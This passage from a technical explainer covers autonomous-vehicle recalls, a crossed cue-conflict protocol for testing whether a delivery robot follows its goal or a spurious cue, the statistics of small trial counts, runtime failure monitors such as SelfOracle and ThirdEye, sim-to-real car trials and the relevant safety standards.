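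Zoox reported that this was its only such event and that nobody was hurt. It first took extra steps to keep its vehicles away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. In the original version of its report, Zoox describes the update as an improvement to an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so the vehicle that entered the fire scene already had some means of detecting smoke, but it did not work well enough.

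Other companies also had trouble at emergency scenes. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other responders.

### How the faults came to light

In all six cases, the fault became public only after something went wrong on a road.

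| Case | What revealed the fault | Earlier safeguard that did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | The company's field monitoring | Any checks on the August 2025 software release |
| Waymo, flooded road | An event on the road; who noticed it is not stated | Flood detection, which slowed the car but did not stop it |
| Waymo, construction zones | Events on the road; who noticed them first is not stated | For the Bay Area, the company's response to the Phoenix events |
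| Zoox, smoke | An event that required a remote operator | The existing smoke detection |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Crash reports to the regulator | The degradation detection system and the driver |
| Uber, Tempe | A fatal crash | About 50,000 runs of the route, and the operator |

Tests before release may still be useful, because a fault that a company fixes before release never leads to a recall. Recall records therefore contain only the faults that testing missed. The recall reports by Waymo and Zoox also do not describe what testing the software had passed, so it is unclear whether Waymo had tested its cars on closed ramps and been satisfied, or had not tested them there.

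The reports also leave out successes. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day, which suggests that something about the site or the software caused the trouble repeatedly. But Waymo doesn't report how many of its cars handled the same closure correctly, or how its cars behaved at other closures that month. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or compare closures that had cones with closures that had only signs. Voluntary figures can instead leave out failures, as comma.ai's trip counts left out crashes.

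A fault that appears mainly in one kind of place can still be a useful lead. Zoox filed an earlier recall in December 2025 because its vehicles sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Either a network that had learned something wrong about the layout of intersections or a badly tuned rule for making turns could cause this. Zoox is best placed to find out, because it can replay its recordings in simulation and change the lane markings while keeping the traffic the same.

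## How to design a test that separates the cue from the goal

A recall report can show that a car went to the wrong place, but it seldom explains why. Developers who still have the robot, the software and the building can often find the cause by running trials in which reaching the goal and following each suspected cue require different movements.

Suppose an office robot carries parcels to a yellow bin. During training, the bin always stood in the same bay, just past the point where two corridors cross. The bay was on the robot's left, its entrance was a narrow alcove, and a window made it brighter than the corridor opposite. The robot now delivers reliably, and its developers want to know whether it is looking for the bin or using these other cues to find the bay.

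### A protocol for the delivery robot

1. List the suspected cues and write down where the robot would go if it followed each one. Here they are location (the familiar bay), layout (the alcove), light (the brighter side) and heading (the way the robot already points). The robot may also just turn left out of habit.
2. Find a way to put each cue on either side of the robot. The bin is easy to move. Partitions can form the alcove on either side, and a lamp can replace the window. The bay itself can't move, but a robot that approaches the crossroads from the opposite direction has it on the right. For heading, start the robot pointing five degrees to the left or right.
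3. Cross the bin's position with the four cues. Five things that can each be on the left or right give 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Run each one once, in random order.
4. Keep everything else the same, including the software version, the bin, the speed, the starting distance and the positions of the doors.
5. Record which way the robot turned first, where it stopped, whether it signalled arrival, and any collision or human intervention, as well as whether it reached the bin.
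6. Decide before the first run what result will count as evidence of a shortcut.

A robot that looks for the bin succeeds in all 32 runs. One that heads for the familiar bay turns toward it in all 32 runs but finds the bin in only 16, because the bin and the bay are on the same side in half of the arrangements. A robot that follows the lamp also finds the bin in 16 runs, and so does one that always turns left. The last three robots all have a success rate of 50%, so you can tell them apart only from the record of where they went.

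A reasonable threshold is 24 matching turns out of 32. A robot that chose sides by tossing a coin would have a 0.35% chance of matching any given cue that often. With six explanations to check (the bin, the four cues and the left-turn habit), the chance of at least one false match is at most about 2%.

Vierling and colleagues used a similar crossed design in their simulated warehouse, combining eight patterns of blocked aisles with three starts and three goals. They also swapped camera images between recorded runs, an easy first check that can identify which cues are worth testing in a physical trial.

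Moving the bin also helps developers tell a shortcut from a loss of competence, as long as they retest the original arrangement on the same day.

| Bin in its usual place | Bin moved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the bin | Reaches the bin | The robot follows the bin, at least here |
| Reaches the bin | Drives smoothly to the old bay and stops | A shortcut, though the cue may still be unclear |
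| Reaches the bin | Wanders, gets stuck or collides | A loss of competence in the new arrangement |
| Fails | Fails | A general fault, which says nothing about cues |

If the robot goes to the old bay, the developers should also check that it can reach the bin's new position, by closing the corridor to the old bay and running the trial again. If the robot then drives to the bin and stops there, it must have gone to the old bay for some reason other than being unable to reach the bin.

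The protocol can only identify cues on the list. If the robot finds the bin in about half of the runs and its turns match none of those cues, something else is determining where it turns. Repeating the trials on another floor, the physical equivalent of a geographic split, removes every familiar place at once. This can show that the robot depended on the old floor, but not which feature it relied on.

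### How much a few trials can show

In the trials by Vierling and colleagues with a four-legged robot, one policy reached the named object in 7 of 24 attempts and another in 20 of 24. A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit such a result. For n independent trials with a share p of successes, the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

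For 7 successes, this is (0.372 ± 0.199) / 1.160, or about 15% to 49%. For 20 successes, it is about 64% to 93%. The intervals don't overlap, so the second policy is almost certainly better. But the first interval is too wide to show whether the weaker policy did better than the 33% expected from choosing among the three objects at random.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score at the 95% level, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

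| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Guerrier and colleagues ran three trials per model in most settings, so the two models that had no collisions in the corridor trials could still have a high collision rate there.

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs in one arrangement are not independent. The bin, the lamp and the starting point are the same each time, so the robot sees nearly the same pictures and will probably make the same choice. Suppose the developers run four arrangements five times each and see no failures. If the repeats always agree, they have only four independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 53%.

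Repeated runs in the same arrangement usually agree only partly. The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per arrangement and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same arrangement. With three runs per arrangement and a correlation of 0.5, 24 trials are equivalent to about 12 independent trials, and the interval for 20 successes widens to 55–95%.

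The correlation can also be negative. Vierling and colleagues used eight arrangements and asked for each of three objects once per arrangement. A robot that ignored the instruction and always walked to one of the objects would succeed exactly once per arrangement, so it would always score 8 out of 24. The ordinary formula would then overstate the uncertainty. In either case, it is safer to treat each arrangement as the unit of analysis, for example by resampling whole arrangements when calculating the interval.

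The 32-run protocol avoids repeats, but every run uses the same crossroads and the same trained copy of the policy. The result may not hold for another crossroads or for a copy trained from a different random seed.

### Changing the scenery by program

Rearranging a corridor 32 times is slow, so researchers have also generated test images automatically. But the correct output is hard to know for an image that no human driver ever saw. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a system's outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, adding fog to a picture doesn't change the shape of the road, so the steering angle should stay roughly the same.

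Their program altered recorded road images by adding rain or fog, changing the brightness, or slightly shifting the view. It also searched for combinations of changes that activated more of the network's units. It reported an error when

(θ_human − θ_altered)² > λ × MSE

where θ_human is the human driver's steering angle, θ_altered is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ.

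With λ set to 5, the program reported 6,339 errors in three networks from a public steering competition. The researchers checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false positives. One network in fog accounted for 4,112 of the errors, so the total is a poor measure of the other two. The total also depends heavily on λ: errors in rain fell from 6,133 to 63 as λ rose from 1 to 10. At λ = 5, one of the networks could be about 14 degrees off before the program reported an error.

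Tian and colleagues then retrained one network on some of the altered images. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But they split the altered images randomly into training and test sets, so both sets came from the same recording.

DeepTest works open-loop, one steering prediction at a time. It also tests only whether the action stays the same when the scenery changes. A robot that always drives to the end of the corridor could pass such a test perfectly, because fog would not change its route. A test that exposes this robot has to keep the scenery the same, change the goal, and check that the action changes. The pairs of instructions at the *NavBind* forks did this.

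### Warnings while the car is driving

Some faults will get past any test, so several teams have built monitors that try to predict a failure a few seconds ahead. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one called SelfOracle:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trains on pictures from normal driving.
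2. The program measures how much each reconstruction differs from the original. Unfamiliar pictures usually reconstruct badly.
3. It fits a probability curve to the errors from normal driving and sets a threshold that only a chosen share, such as 5%, should exceed.
4. On the road, it averages the error over several frames and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

The researchers tested the alarm system on 72 simulated drives, most with darkness, rain, snow or fog that was absent from the driving networks' training data. An alarm counted only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

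| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods, each about three seconds long, that triggered an alarm, so 4.6% is roughly one false alarm a minute in ordinary driving. At that setting, only 28% of the alarms in changed conditions came before a real failure.

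*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors the driving network instead of the camera image. It computes the network's attention maps, which resemble saliency maps, and treats an unusual map as a warning. The paper reports that this method predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead.

It did less well in a later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The comparison also included ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. An ensemble raises an alarm when its networks' steering predictions diverge.

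| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye was also about 100 times slower than the ensembles. In the tests with normal weather and faulty driving networks, SelfOracle predicted 57% of the failures, while the ensemble of ten predicted 95%.

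None of these monitors is designed to detect a spatial shortcut. If the crate has moved to a side room, the corridor ahead still looks just as it did in training, so nothing in the image would trigger SelfOracle's alarm. An ensemble would also miss the shortcut if all its members had learned to drive to the end of the corridor. It might help if the members had learned different cues, as the maze agents trained from different random seeds did, because they would disagree when the cues conflicted.

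More recent results show that such monitors are still far from everyday use. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors that predict whether a planner's path will lead to a collision in recorded traffic. With one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor detected 34–54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. Detecting 71–84% meant accepting a false alarm every 30 seconds. The comparison used only 50 minutes of recordings, too little to measure a more tolerable rate such as one false alarm an hour.

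A monitor that checks only for danger can miss a wrong destination. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two monitors that handled collisions and unsafe driving detected none of the simulated faults that made a mission impossible to complete. Another monitor, which checked whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas, raised mission success from 44% to 73%. A comparable safeguard for the delivery robot would check its position against the delivery address, using a map and position estimate that the policy does not control. This would catch a delivery to the wrong bay even if nobody knew which cue had caused the error.

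### Small cars in simulation and on a track

Physical trials need not involve a full-sized vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a car one-sixteenth of normal size on an 11-metre track and built a matching simulation. They trained three steering networks separately for each setting, then altered the camera images while the cars drove. With noise, blur, artificial weather and similar changes, they compared 285 combinations of network and image change:

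- In 58%, the failure was equally severe in both settings, or there was no failure in either.
- In 27%, the physical car did worse.
- In 15%, the simulated car did worse.

Changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation produced a larger gap between the simulated and physical cars. The simulated cars completed 18 of 45 such laps without leaving the track, and the physical cars completed 7. By contrast, adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to mislead a network, were never more effective on the physical car than in simulation and were often less effective.

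These figures compare individual test conditions, whereas the sim-to-real correlation measure would compare whole policies. A team could use a comparison of conditions to decide which tests it can safely leave to the simulator. However, the cars only had to follow a lane and had no choice of destination, so the experiment can't show whether a simulator would reveal a shortcut that competes with a goal.

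In normal driving, the steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed measurably different paths. A test of steering predictions alone would have missed the difference.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of physical tests. The simulated cars had passed in 86 conditions, and the researchers kept for physical testing only the half in which the network had been least certain. This avoided 44 physical tests but missed 4 of the physical cars' 25 failures in those conditions. They estimate that this saved about 13 hours, although 44 tests at their stated average of five minutes would take less than four.

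### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. If a car had learned to follow its usual lanes regardless of signs, a closed ramp would be a triggering condition. The standard also calls for monitoring after release and a plan to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, including those in new locations.

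Under UL 4600, a voluntary US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe where it will operate. The developer must review that argument when the vehicle moves to a new kind of location or its software changes significantly. The standard does not set a pass mark or a fixed list of driving tests.

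UN rules bind manufacturers in countries that apply them. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It combines set tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer must assess whether a software update affects an approved feature and, if so, seek approval for the change. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft combined a safety case, an audit, track and road tests, and monitoring in service.

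In early 2026, the United States did not require automated driving systems to pass a federal driving test before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. They must report certain crashes to NHTSA and recall vehicles with safety defects, including defects introduced by an update. Some states, such as California, also require permits. Both the UN and US rules were under revision in 2026, so a company should check the current texts.

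None of ISO 21448, UL 4600, the two UN regulations in force or the US federal standards specifically requires a cue-conflict test. A developer could use one as evidence under ISO 21448 or UL 4600, which are voluntary, and an auditor could reasonably ask for one. The road-vehicle rules do not apply to an indoor delivery robot.

Testing such a robot takes little time or money. Runs with the small cars averaged five minutes, so 32 runs would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, plus the time to move the partitions and lamps. Kadian and colleagues needed about six minutes per physical run in their laboratory. A small car and track cost Stocco and colleagues about $500. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes longer, because it requires 299 runs without a failure, or about 25 hours, and each run needs a new arrangement. With full-sized vehicles, the same design also requires a closed track and safety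 staff, so developers would probably run most of the combinations in simulation and keep the physical trials for the cues that seem to matter.
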